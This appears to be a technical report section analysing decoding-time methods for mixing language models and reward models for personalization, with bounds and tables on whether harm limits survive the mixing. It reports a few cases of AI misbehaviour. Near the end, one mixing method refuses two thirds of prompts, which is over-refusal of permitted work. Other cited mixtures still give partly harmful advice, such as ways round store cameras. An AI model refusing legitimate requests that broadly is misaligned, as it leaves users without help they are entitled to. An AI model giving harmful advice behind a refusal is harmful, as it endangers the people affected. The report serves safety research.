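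Shi and colleagues also consider training penalties other than the usual KL divergence, each of which leads to its own combining rule. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) group such rules into one family, which includes the product, the harmonic mean, the minimum, and the plain average that random routing produces. Of these four, only the plain average lacks the veto effect.

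Requiring stricter agreement between the components does not prevent a harmful compromise. In the pharmacist's example, A is the full account, B is the referral to the leaflet, and C is the harmful bare figure. Each component gives C a probability of 4.7 percent, but their equally weighted product gives it 78.7 percent. With the harmonic mean, C gets 99.6 percent, and with the minimum, 99.8 percent.

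### From whole responses to single tokens

Sampling from the product exactly would require a sum over every possible response. MOD avoids this with two approximations.

The first is to look for one good response instead of sampling. Shi and colleagues prove that the response with the highest product solves a related problem. Among all responses whose combined reward reaches a certain threshold, it is the one with the highest probability under the reference model. Finding it would still mean searching all responses, so MOD uses *greedy search*, which takes the best token at each step and never goes back. The second approximation is to mix the components' probabilities for the next token instead of their probabilities for whole responses. Together these give the rule

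$$y_t=\arg\max_{s}\;\prod_i \pi_i(s\mid x,\,y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

where s ranges over the possible next tokens and y_<t is the text so far.

A system that always takes the top choice gives one fixed answer to each prompt, so its harm rate on that prompt is either 0 or 100 percent. If the provider always took the most probable whole response, the pharmacist's expert component would always give A and the brief component would always give B, so neither would produce harm in a test. But C, the harmful answer, has the highest product for every coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7, so a user in that range would get it every time.

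Mixing per token can raise or lower the harm rate, depending on how the responses begin. The following figures are calculations for the pharmacist's equal mixture, with sampling instead of greedy search:

| Responses that share a first token | Probability of C |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| A and B | 4.7% |
| A and C | 85.6% |

When A and B share a first token, that token only determines whether the response is C. Both components give C a probability of 4.7 percent, so the mixture does too. Their predictions differ only at the second token, when C is no longer possible. When A and C share a first token, the expert component favors that token because of A, and the brief component then strongly favors C over A at the second token.

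*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction (2018)* derives an exact correction for this error in the general reinforcement learning setting. Applied to text, the correction multiplies each token's mixed probability by the overlap that remains between the components after that token. Where A and B share an opening, the components overlap by only 0.013 once they have started on it, so the correction makes that opening much rarer and raises C from 4.7 percent back to 78.7 percent. The more accurate decoder is far more harmful in this case because it comes closer to an optimum that does not account for harm.

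Chan and colleagues offer a practical way to approximate the exact product. Their sampler grows many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly replaces those that fit the whole-response product poorly with copies of those that fit it well. As the number of parallel responses grows, the sampler converges to the exact product, so its harm rate converges to the product's harm rate.

The size of the gap in practice depends on the components. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small early language model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", then combined the two sets of predictions. Per-token mixing favored generic endings such as "a great guy", which start with words that are likely under both prompts. The whole-response product favored "Carl Sagan". They also scored 200 endings under a prompt for someone who was both a physicist and an author. Those scores correlated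 at 0.958 with the whole-response product and only 0.090 with per-token mixing.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, found that the gap between per-token mixing and the exact product mattered less. They mixed small models trained on measurable features of text, such as readability, and compared the two distributions over responses of up to 96 tokens. The divergence ranged from 0.62 to 2.72, so a typical response's probability differed by a factor of about 2 to 15. Yet the combined reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and per-token mixing came closer than the exact product to a model trained on the combined reward. These results concern style, and an average reward could stay just as steady if the probability of a rare harmful response changed tenfold.

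### What the theorems promise

Real components are not ideally trained. Shi and colleagues' Theorem 4 limits how much the user loses as a result:

$$V^*-V\;\le\;2\,e^{C}L$$

V is the value of the training objective for the user's combined reward, measured in units of β and including the penalty for moving away from the reference model. V* is the best possible value. L is the largest difference, over all responses, between a component's actual and ideal log-probabilities. C is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference model to each actual or ideal component.

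If L is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.54 when C is 1 and at most 4.0 when C is 3. Keeping L small is hard because errors accumulate over a response. A component that is off by 1 percent at each of 300 tokens, always in the same direction, has an L of about 3. The theorem applies to the whole-response product, so it doesn't cover errors from greedy search or per-token mixing.

The theorem has no term for harm, but its proof indirectly links the loss to harm. The loss equals the KL divergence between the actual mixture and the ideal one, and by Pinsker's inequality, their harm rates differ by at most the square root of half that divergence. For this bound to keep the harm rates within one percentage point of each other, the loss would have to be below 0.0002. A provider with nearly perfect components could then use a limit on the ideal mixture's harm rate to limit the actual mixture's.

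The ideal mixture may not meet the limit itself, in which case there is no limit to transfer. In the pharmacist's example, L is zero and Theorem 4 guarantees that the whole-response mixture loses nothing, but that mixture breaks the 5 percent limit that both components meet.

Similar guarantees in robotics concern combined reward. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combined robot skills by adding their value estimates and proved that the divergence between the skills' policies limits the loss. One of their robots stacked Lego blocks while avoiding a tower. Avoidance was one of the two combined skills, so it could be traded against stacking, which a safety limit would not allow.

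Hamidieh and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards that the components cover only approximately, provided the approximation is good for every response. In practice they measure the fit on a sample, and they warn that one rare response missing from the sample can dominate the error. They have not tested whether their method predicts rare failures. Safety-tested components are designed to produce harmful responses only rarely, so a sample-based check is least reliable for the responses a provider most needs to detect.

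### A bound for token-by-token mixing

The bound from overlap extends to systems that mix one token at a time. At each step, the system divides the mixed scores by their sum, and this sum is the components' overlap for the next token:

$$O_t=\sum_{s}\prod_i p_i(s\mid x,\,y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole response of T tokens:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\prod_i p_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}}{O_1\,O_2\cdots O_T}$$

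Let P be the smallest value that the product of overlaps takes along any harmful response. Adding up the harmful responses and applying Hölder's inequality as before gives

$$h_{\text{mix}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{P}\prod_i h_i^{\,w_i}$$

Because the overlaps multiply, the bound loosens exponentially with length. The table shows by what factor it exceeds the bound for components that agree completely:

| Overlap at each token | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens |
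|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 152 |
| 0.95 | 169 | over 100 billion |

If the overlap is 0.99 at each of 500 tokens, the product is 0.0066, and component harm rates of 1 percent no longer put any limit on the mixture's harm rate. To guarantee that the mixture's harm rate is at most 1 percent, the provider would need components with harm rates below 0.007 percent.

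This calculation shows that the guarantee weakens as the response gets longer, but harm need not rise. Suppose the first token determines whether a response complies with a dangerous request, both components give compliance a 1 percent probability, and they differ only in style afterwards. The mixture's harm rate is then exactly 1 percent at any length, although the bound soon becomes useless. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning (2021)* reports the same pattern for the error in combined value estimates, which grows with the number of steps and shrinks as the components overlap more.

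A provider can record the overlaps with little extra work, since the system computes them anyway. It could also use the bound to limit harm by withholding any response whose running product falls below a threshold such as 0.5. If each component had a harm rate of 1 percent, the mixture would then deliver harmful responses at most 2 percent of the time. But at an overlap of 0.99 per token, the product falls below 0.5 after 69 tokens, so the system would withhold nearly every answer longer than a short paragraph.

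### Helpfulness, harmlessness and humor

In the experiment with the most detailed published results, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained one component for each of three reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and tested ten mixtures on 2,000 prompts. On harmlessness, the helpful component scored −1.15, the harmless component 1.62 and the humorous component 0.45. The "average" column below, calculated from these scores, shows what random routing would achieve.

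| Coefficients (helpful, harmless, humor) | Average | MOD | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| one third each | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
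| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.71 | −0.84 | −0.92 |

MOD was more harmless than the average of its components in nine of the ten mixtures and fell below it when the user strongly favored helpfulness. Rewarded Soups, which interpolates the same components' weights, fell below the average in seven. The hypothesis that an interpolated network scores at least as well as the average of its components did not hold for harmlessness here. No mixture of either kind was less harmless than the helpful component. These are average scores from a reward model with no threshold for harm, so they don't measure how often responses were harmful.

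In one published sample, a user asks for help finding a hit man in Florida. The harmlessness component's reply is an apology and a claim to know nobody, while the humor component's is "I know a guy." The equal MOD mixture compromises between the two at each token, producing an apology and a claim not to know anyone in Florida. This reply declines the request but treats it as a matter of local contacts.

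### "Better" and "Safer" models

Shi and colleagues also trained two components from Alpaca-7B on comparisons of answers from the BeaverTails dataset, one to learn which answer was better and the other which was safer. They repeated this with four training penalties and tested on 200 prompts. MOD generally offered better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than Rewarded Soups. With the usual KL penalty, MOD was slightly worse than a method that retrains a model for each preference.

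These comparisons plot one average score against another and don't test a limit. Averages can hide unsafe answers. In one sample, a user plans to steal from a store and wants help disabling its cameras. With components trained under one of the less common penalties, the "Better" component helps and the "Safer" component refuses. The mixture calls the plan a really bad idea, then suggests looking for a back door or a security flaw and wishes the user good luck. A test that identified refusals by their opening words would score this answer as safe.

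Coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 can reverse the safety objective. With a coefficient of 2 on the "Better" component and −1 on the "Safer" component, the harmlessness score was −11.96, compared with −8.26 for the "Better" component alone. A provider must therefore keep coefficients between 0 and 1.

### Three TÜLU models

The strongest result for safety comes from mixing three existing models of different sizes. CodeTÜLU-2-7B, which specializes in programming, scored 5 for toxicity on ToxiGen (lower is better in this setup) and 41.7 for coding. TÜLU-2-HH-13B, which was tuned for safety, scored 0 for toxicity and 26.2 for coding. TÜLU-2-Ultra-13B, which was tuned for general quality, scored 1.1 and 27.4.

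| Coefficients (code, safety, general) | Average toxicity of components | Toxicity of mixture | Coding score of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 35.4 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 3.9 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

All three mixtures were far less toxic than random routing would be, probably because of the veto effect. The safety model may still give toxic text some probability despite its score of 0, but a very low probability works as a partial veto. The effect weakened when the safety model's coefficient fell from 0.33 to 0.10. Between the last two rows, toxicity hardly changed even though the most toxic model's coefficient rose from 0.57 to 0.75, which suggests that the safety model's coefficient mattered most. Greedy search probably helped too, since it avoids rare outputs of every kind.

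The nearly equal mixture scored 22.0 on coding, below all three components. Logit mixing can therefore produce a model that is worse than every component on one measured property, even if it beats their average on another, such as toxicity.

The three models also differed in toxicity, which is when a veto helps, but the pharmacist's two components are equally safe. None of these experiments mixes components that all meet the same strict harm limit but differ strongly in style, so the most worrying case remains untested.

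### Tests and successors since 2025

Hamidieh and colleagues compared mixtures with models trained on the combined reward. They trained two components from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. About half of the training prompts were harmful requests. They then trained three more models on blends of the two rewards. The mixtures' gain in combined reward differed from the trained models' gain by a median of 7 or 22 percent, depending on how they set the coefficients. In all three cases, the mixture diverged less from the trained model than the reference model did, but a median of 58 percent of the reference model's divergence remained.

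A mixture can also earn nearly the same reward as a trained model while behaving differently. In another set of tests, the team trained components with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of ranked answers. The mixtures came fairly close to the trained models' rewards, but in 19 of 32 cases the mixture's predictions were no closer to the trained model's than the reference model's were. A harm test on a model trained for one user's combined reward is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the mixture with the same coefficients.

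To match the strength of training, Hamidieh and colleagues sometimes multiply all the coefficients by a factor above 1, such as 2 for one mixture of eight rewards. The coefficients then sum to more than one, which gives the reference model a negative exponent, and the overlap bound doesn't cover such a mixture.

*ALIGNBEAM (2026)* uses mixing for safety by combining a model's predictions with those of a safety-trained model, even if the two divide text into different tokens. Across five pairs of models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 38.1 to 91.5 percent on the AdvBench benchmark and from 25.9 to 76.4 percent on HarmBench. Accuracy on mathematical and medical questions fell by 0.4 percentage points. Part of the gain in refusals came from the search procedure, which compares several candidate openings. In one test of this procedure, refusals were about 25 percentage points higher with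 a safety-trained partner model than with one that had no safety training.

Most of the effect came from the first few tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, mixing predictions for only the first three tokens raised refusals from 30.4 to 92.7 percent. This suggests that a provider could give the safety model a large, fixed coefficient at the start of every response and apply the user's coefficients afterwards. The risk is that harmful advice can still follow an initial refusal, as it did in the answer about the store cameras.

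Other successors select one model's token at each step instead of mixing predictions. *Collab (2025)* has several models propose a next token and picks the one with the highest estimated long-term reward, so no single model generates the full response. Collab's theoretical analysis covers loss in the target reward, but not harm.

### Exact mixing in diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears. At each step, it samples the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A product of Gaussians raised to powers is again a Gaussian, so a provider can calculate the mixture at each step exactly. In Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, the mean and variance of the mixture are

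$$\sigma_w^2=\Big(\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu_w=\sigma_w^2\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i$$

where μ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance of component i. Components with less variance, which are more certain about the next image, pull the mixture further towards their own mean.

The method is exact for a training objective in which Zhang and colleagues score each step by the reward expected if the original model finished the image, although in use the mixture finishes it. They note that an earlier method, DeRaDiff, samples the same way. DeRaDiff is considered approximate because it starts from the usual objective for the finished image. Hamidieh and colleagues derive a correction term for that objective. The term depends on how the components' overlap changes with the current image, and practical systems omit it.

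Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with one reward for matching the prompt and another for aesthetic quality. With equal coefficients, the mixture scored 0.61 and 0.26 on the two rewards, compared with 0.38 and 0.04 for interpolated weights. The mixture took twice as long per image because two models had to run. They did not measure safety.

A mixture can still produce a harmful compromise when it is calculated exactly. Suppose a step has one dimension, the two components have means of 0 and 6 with a variance of 1, and values between 2 and 4 lead to a harmful image. Each component lands in that range 2.3 percent of the time. Their equal mixture has a mean of 3 and lands there 68 percent of the time.

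The overlaps also multiply over the denoising steps, as they do over tokens. If two components have the same variance and their means are half a standard deviation apart, measured over all pixels together, their overlap is 0.97 at each step. After 50 steps the product is 0.21, and the bound on the harm rate is almost five times looser.

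## Adding a shared safety value function to a personal reward

A provider can run one language model, rather than combining several, and guide its choice of text with a personal reward that differs between users and a safety score that is the same for everyone. Users then can't reduce the safety score's influence, which fits the rule that personal settings must not override the provider's limits. The provider also trains and tests the safety score only once. However, the score predicts how a response will end, and it may be inaccurate because the personal reward changes how responses end.

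### Choosing text by its predicted outcome

The safety score comes from the scorer for unfinished responses that Mudgal and colleagues use in Controlled Decoding. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to train it. The reference model generates responses to many prompts, a reward model scores each finished response, and the scorer learns to predict that final score from every earlier point in the text. If the reward is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the scorer learns to estimate the probability that the finished response will be harmful.

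With a personal reward added, the system would write each response as follows:

1. The language model proposes candidates for the next piece of text.
2. The personal reward model scores how well each candidate suits the user.
3. The safety value function predicts the harm rate of responses that begin with the text so far plus that candidate.
4. The system combines both scores with the model's own probabilities, picks a candidate, and starts again from the longer text.

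If r(z) is the personal score of candidate z, h(z) the predicted harm rate and c the penalty for harm, the combined choice is

$$\pi(z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(z)-c\,h(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

A candidate can be a single token or a block of many tokens. In the token version, the formula adjusts the probability of each possible next token. In the block version, the reference model writes several blocks, say four, and the system keeps the one with the best score. This resembles the common practice of generating several complete responses and keeping the best, but the user waits only for a block, not a whole response. Mudgal and colleagues point out that the block version does not aim to solve the KL-penalized training problem exactly.

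### PAD's personal reward

PAD supplies the personal half of this system. Its reward model gives every candidate token a list of feature scores and turns each user's stated preference into a matching list of numbers, w_p. After the text s, PAD picks the token a with the highest value of

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(a\mid s)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbf{w}_p^{\top}\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

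The first term reflects how likely the token is under the base model. The second is the sum of the feature scores, each multiplied by the user's number for that feature. This report writes γ where Chen and colleagues write β, because a larger γ strengthens the personal reward, whereas a larger β elsewhere weakens it. Chen and colleagues set γ to 1 and consider only the base model's ten most probable tokens.

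Their Theorem 1 concerns users whose preferences the system has not met before. Suppose it already has the optimal value functions for preferences w_1 to w_n, and at each step takes the token that looks best under any of them. For a new preference w_{n+1}, its loss compared with the optimum is at most

$$|H|\;\phi_{\max}\;\min_j\lVert \mathbf{w}_{n+1}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert$$

φ_max is the largest possible size of the feature list, and H is by convention the number of steps. The bound grows with the distance to the nearest known preference. With 128 tokens, a φ_max of 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 12.8.

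This theorem bounds the loss in the user's own reward, so the bound is zero when a new user's preference exactly matches a known one, however much harm that preference causes. The theory behind PAD could be more useful for assessing safety. It computes the expected total of each feature under a given policy, which gives the expected value of any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. If harm were such a reward, a provider could calculate its expected value for each personally guided model instead of for the base model. PAD does not include this step, and harm may not be a weighted sum of its features.

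PAD's harmlessness results are mostly good. On the prompts from Personalized Soups, with harmlessness as the only goal, GPT-4 preferred PAD's answers to the base model's in 92 percent of comparisons. However, the score from one harmlessness reward model rose from 0.83 to 1.03, while the score from another fell from 0.97 to 0.93. With helpfulness and humor as additional goals, GPT-4 preferred PAD's answers in 87 percent of comparisons, and both scores were slightly higher than the base model's, at 0.85 and 0.98.

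Harmlessness was one of the user's goals in all these cases. For preferences absent from training, such as creative or expert answers, Chen and colleagues report how often PAD's answers won in GPT-4 evaluations, but not how harmful those answers were. They found that harmlessness began to fall once γ passed a certain point, which they attribute to the steered text moving too far from the base model's knowledge.

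### The assumed continuation and the actual one

The safety value function assumes that the reference model writes the rest of the response, but the personally guided model writes it.

Suppose the pharmacist has again asked for a maximum dose, and the response so far gives the figure. The reference model goes on to list the exceptions 98 percent of the time and stops 2 percent of the time. Stopping is harmful because it leaves the exceptions out, so the safety value function correctly reports a risk of 2 percent. This user likes brevity, and the personal reward for stopping is 4 points higher than for going on. With β = 1, the probability that the guided model stops is

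$$\frac{0.02\,e^{4}}{0.98+0.02\,e^{4}}=53\%$$

The safety value function has made no mistake about the reference model, but its 2 percent says little about the system that is answering. The gap depends on the size of the personal reward:

| Personal reward for the harmful continuation | Predicted harm rate | Actual harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 2% | 29% |
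| 4 | 2% | 53% |
| 5 | 2% | 75% |

The provider can limit this error by limiting the personal reward. If the total reward for the rest of the response can vary by at most Δ, guidance multiplies the odds of harm by at most exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 4 and β = 1, this bound is about 55, so the provider could promise a harm rate of at most 1 percent wherever the reference model's rate is below about 1 in 5,400. But rewards for single tokens add up, so a preference that can shift each token's score by only 0.1 reaches a Δ of 4 after 40 tokens and 20 after 200. At 200 tokens, the bound is in the hundreds of millions.

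There is some evidence that scorers still work when the base model changes. Mudgal and colleagues report that the benefits of their method carry over to a base model that was not used to train the scorer. Chen and colleagues applied one PAD reward model to four further base models, and none of the harmlessness scores fell. These results are averages, though, and a change from 2 to 5 percent on a few prompts would hardly move an average. Switching to another general-purpose model is also a milder test than adding a personal reward, which pushes the text towards particular continuations that may be the harmful ones.

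### Once per block or at every token

The safety score can still prevent the harmful stop if the system computes it again before the response ends. When the candidates are "stop" and "go on", stopping would leave a finished response that lacks the exceptions, so the scorer should predict a harm rate near 100 percent for it. A penalty of 10 lowers the probability of stopping from 53 percent to 0.005 percent. A penalty of 3 lowers it only to 5 percent, because a strong personal reward can outweigh an additive penalty.

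Checking the score only after each block can also work if the system has several blocks to choose from. The table assumes that the personally guided model writes the blocks independently, that each block contains the decision to stop or go on, and that the system picks a harmless block whenever there is one.

| When the system consults the safety score | Probability of the harmful stop |
|---|---|
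| Before the block only | 53% |
| After the block, with 4 candidates | 8% |
| After the block, with 16 candidates | 0.004% |
| At every token, with a penalty of 10 | 0.005% |

In the block version of Controlled Decoding, the reference model generates the candidates, so the safety score's assumption holds within each block. The personal reward affects only the choice among them. Even if that choice ignores safety, the damage is limited, because choosing among 16 candidates can make any one continuation at most 16 times as probable as it was under the reference model. In the pharmacist's case, at least one of 16 candidates stops after the figure 28 percent of the time, so selecting only for brevity would cause harm in 28 percent of cases.

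The limit applies to each choice, so it compounds over a response. Choosing once among 16 complete responses raises the harm rate at most 16-fold, but two successive choices allow a 256-fold increase, and after sixteen the limit is too large to guarantee anything. The upper limits that Son and colleagues report for KL divergence from the reference model also rise with more choices. With 16 candidates per step, the limit was 3.0 for blocks of 256 tokens and 27.7 for blocks of 16 tokens. The shorter blocks also earned more reward, so the setting that steers best also allows the text to move furthest from the model that the value functions assume.

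Checking very often has another drawback. Son and colleagues tested blocks of 4 to 128 tokens on a set of general requests, and blocks of 16 and 32 tokens gave the largest improvement in the lowest-scoring objective. They suspect that the value functions barely distinguish between the candidates when blocks are very short.

Later checks help only while the answer can still be finished harmlessly. A length limit might cut the answer off right after the figure, as could happen in the PAD tests, which stopped every response at 128 tokens. If the product displays text as the model writes it, the pharmacist may act on the figure before the exceptions appear. All the candidates may also be harmful, especially if the system considers only a few. A personal reward can also lead the model to write text of a kind that was rare in the scorer's training data, where even the scorer's predictions about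 the reference model may be poor.

### What reinforcement learning knows about adding value functions

Research on reinforcement learning has studied the same error in general form. In the KL-penalized problem, the value of an unfinished response under reward r is a particular kind of average over the reference model's continuations, V_r = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]. If s is a safety reward, such as −10 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the value for both rewards together follows from the definition:

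$$V_{r+s}\;=\;V_r\;+\;\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{s}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The second average is over continuations by π_r, the personally guided model, so adding the two values is exact if the safety value is averaged over those same continuations. A shared safety value function averages over the reference model's continuations instead, because it has to work for every user.

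In the pharmacist's case, the personal value of the text so far is 0.73. The shared safety value is −0.02 but should be −0.75. The sum is therefore 0.71 instead of −0.02, so the system overrates this opening. If the alternative were an equally likely opening that is always harmless and has no personal reward, the system would choose the risky one 67 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent under exact values. If the system also applies the safety score at every later token, the harm rate stays very low, and the main drawback is that responses start as brief answers and then have to continue.

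The equation also shows which users a shared safety value works for. If the personal reward is unrelated to harm among the reference model's continuations, both averages are equal and the sum is exact. The sum underestimates the risk of harm if the personal reward favors harmful continuations, and overestimates it if the reward favors harmless ones. A provider can estimate how each preference relates to harm from a sample of the reference model's responses, although rare kinds of harm would need a large sample.

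Haarnoja and colleagues added the value estimates of robot skills and concluded that less predictable behaviors, which spread their probability over more actions, may be easier to combine. When the combined reward is a weighted average, with coefficients that sum to one, the exact value equals the averaged value plus β log O, where O is the overlap, described in earlier sections, between the components' continuations from that point. Since O is at most 1, the averaged value is never too low, and it is far too high when the components would continue in very different ways. Less predictable behaviors tend to overlap more, which makes this error smaller.

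### Scoring tokens without a separate value function

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a reward model that is itself a language model. The reward of a response is the logarithm of the probability that this model gives it, so every token has its own share of the reward and the system does not need a separate scorer for unfinished text. With one such model π_i for each objective, the next-token rule is

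$$\pi(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t)\;\prod_i \pi_i(y_t)^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

where α_i is the user's coefficient for objective i. Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt that does not affect the result.

The proof covers complete responses, but the problem of the assumed continuation returns for individual tokens. A reward model's probability for a token depends on the scores of all its possible continuations, including those the base model would almost never write. The rule also mixes logits, with the base model as an additional component, so it can produce a harmful compromise too.

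Xu and colleagues tested the rule on Alpaca-7B with a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. They used GPT-4 to compare the guided model's answers to 500 prompts with the unguided model's. They report better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups and about the same trade-offs as retraining the model for each preference. They let the exponent on harmlessness reach 5 but kept the exponent on helpfulness at or below 1, so the two exponents were not on a common scale.

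Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PARM* that separately trained reward models can conflict when a system adds them. They train a single reward model that takes the user's coefficients as input and adjusts some of its parameters to match. According to *UniARM* (2026), which builds on both GenARM and PARM, GenARM combines the outputs of several reward models, while PARM combines preference-specific parameters inside one.

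Lin and colleagues compared four methods on 1,500 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using 11 settings between full helpfulness and full harmlessness. A higher hypervolume again means better trade-offs. For the last column, they multiplied the rewards by the coefficients the user asked for and averaged the results, so a higher number means the answers follow the settings better.

| Method | Hypervolume | Match with the requested coefficients |
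|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |

GenARM offered better trade-offs than the two methods that combine models, but it followed the requested settings least closely. A provider that adds a separately trained safety score to a personal reward should therefore not expect a given safety coefficient to produce a known amount of safety. PARM fixes this by training the objectives together, but its harmlessness score then varies with the user's coefficients and is no longer the same for everyone. In one published example with the harmlessness coefficient set to zero, the system lists several ways to commit insurance fraud when a user asks how. Neither hypervolume nor the match score sets a minimum for harmlessness.

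### Protecting the lowest-scoring objective

Steering towards one objective can lower the score on another. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used *process reward models*, which score each step of a response, to choose among candidate steps. In tutoring conversations, choosing for accuracy raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71 but lowered student engagement from 0.34 to 0.27. On questions about general values, however, choosing for helpfulness raised both helpfulness, from 0.58 to 0.67, and honesty, from 0.30 to 0.41.

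Shen and colleagues also found evidence that predicting the outcome helps. In mathematics, a scorer trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct, as well as whether the current step was sound, reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for a scorer of steps alone. Their tests of human values cover helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness, so they do not show that step-by-step guidance keeps a model safe.

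Son and colleagues try to protect every objective by steering for whichever is doing worst. Their method, RMOD, looks for the model π that does best when an opponent chooses the coefficients w:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_g w_g\,V_g(\pi)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

V_g(π) is the expected value of objective g when π generates the next block and the reference model generates the rest, so the method has the same mismatch as Controlled Decoding. At the solution, all objectives with a positive coefficient have the same expected value, and any objective with a coefficient of zero has an expected value at least as high. In practice, the system samples 16 blocks from the reference model, adjusts the coefficients over several rounds to favor the weakest objective, and keeps the block with the best weighted score. It then computes new coefficients for the next block.

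The team tested RMOD with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored each answer on both, and an answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the two scores for the reference model's answer. RMOD won 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for steering with equal coefficients, a difference small enough to be due to chance. RMOD's advantage was clearer with five objectives, of which safety scored lowest. RMOD improved safety, while steering with equal coefficients reduced it in exchange for gains on the other objectives.

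RMOD protects whichever objective scores lowest, so it can reduce harmlessness when helpfulness is the lower of the two. In one published example, a user asks the model to name the ugliest part of its body. With equal coefficients, the answer scores 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's answer scores 1.41 and 1.15. Both answers are innocuous, but the same rule would apply to a dangerous request.

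The rule also depends on where zero falls on each scale, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding ten points to every harmlessness score would make harmlessness the highest-scoring objective, and RMOD would stop protecting it. A provider would first have to calibrate the scores, for example so that zero marks the limit of acceptable harm. RMOD also sets all the coefficients itself, so the user can't set any. To avoid this, a provider could treat the user's combined personal reward as one objective and safety as the other.

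### Comparing candidates in pairs

Swiss-Knife deals with mismatched scales by comparing candidates only with each other. A small model proposes seven candidates for the next step of the response, and three reward models score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For each objective, the system subtracts the average of the seven scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. It then weights the results with the user's coefficients and compares candidates in pairs, giving less weight to uncertain scores. Finally, it draws one candidate at random with a mild preference for the winners, so even a clear winner has only about a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

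Karmakar and colleagues prove that without this normalization, an objective's influence is its coefficient multiplied by the spread of its scores. In their system, the typical spread was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty, so equal coefficients would give harmlessness about 52 percent of the influence and honesty 9 percent. Removing the normalization lowered quality from 0.79 to 0.60 and honesty from 0.66 to 0.41, but hardly affected safety. Harmlessness had the largest spread in this system, but in one where it had the smallest, a safety score with an equal coefficient would have very little influence.

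Pairwise comparison also makes the system less sensitive to small errors in the scores. If a system always picks the top candidate, a tiny error can reverse its choice between two nearly equal ones, while Swiss-Knife's probabilities change only gradually. On 125 prompts about harmlessness, Swiss-Knife gave four highly toxic answers (3.2 percent), compared with nine (7.2 percent) for a version that ignored uncertainty and did not use the reward scores in the final draw.

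Swiss-Knife scored 0.964 for safety over the seven preference settings, slightly below the unguided model's 0.975, while quality rose from 0.70 to 0.80. MOD was safer, at 0.991, but refused two thirds of the prompts. Swiss-Knife's safety ranged from 0.955 with all the preference on helpfulness to 0.973 with all of it on harmlessness. This narrow range is reassuring, but it partly reflects weak control, since the correlation between the coefficients and the measured results was only 0.21. The method is also slow, at about 2 tokens per second compared with 24 for the unguided model.

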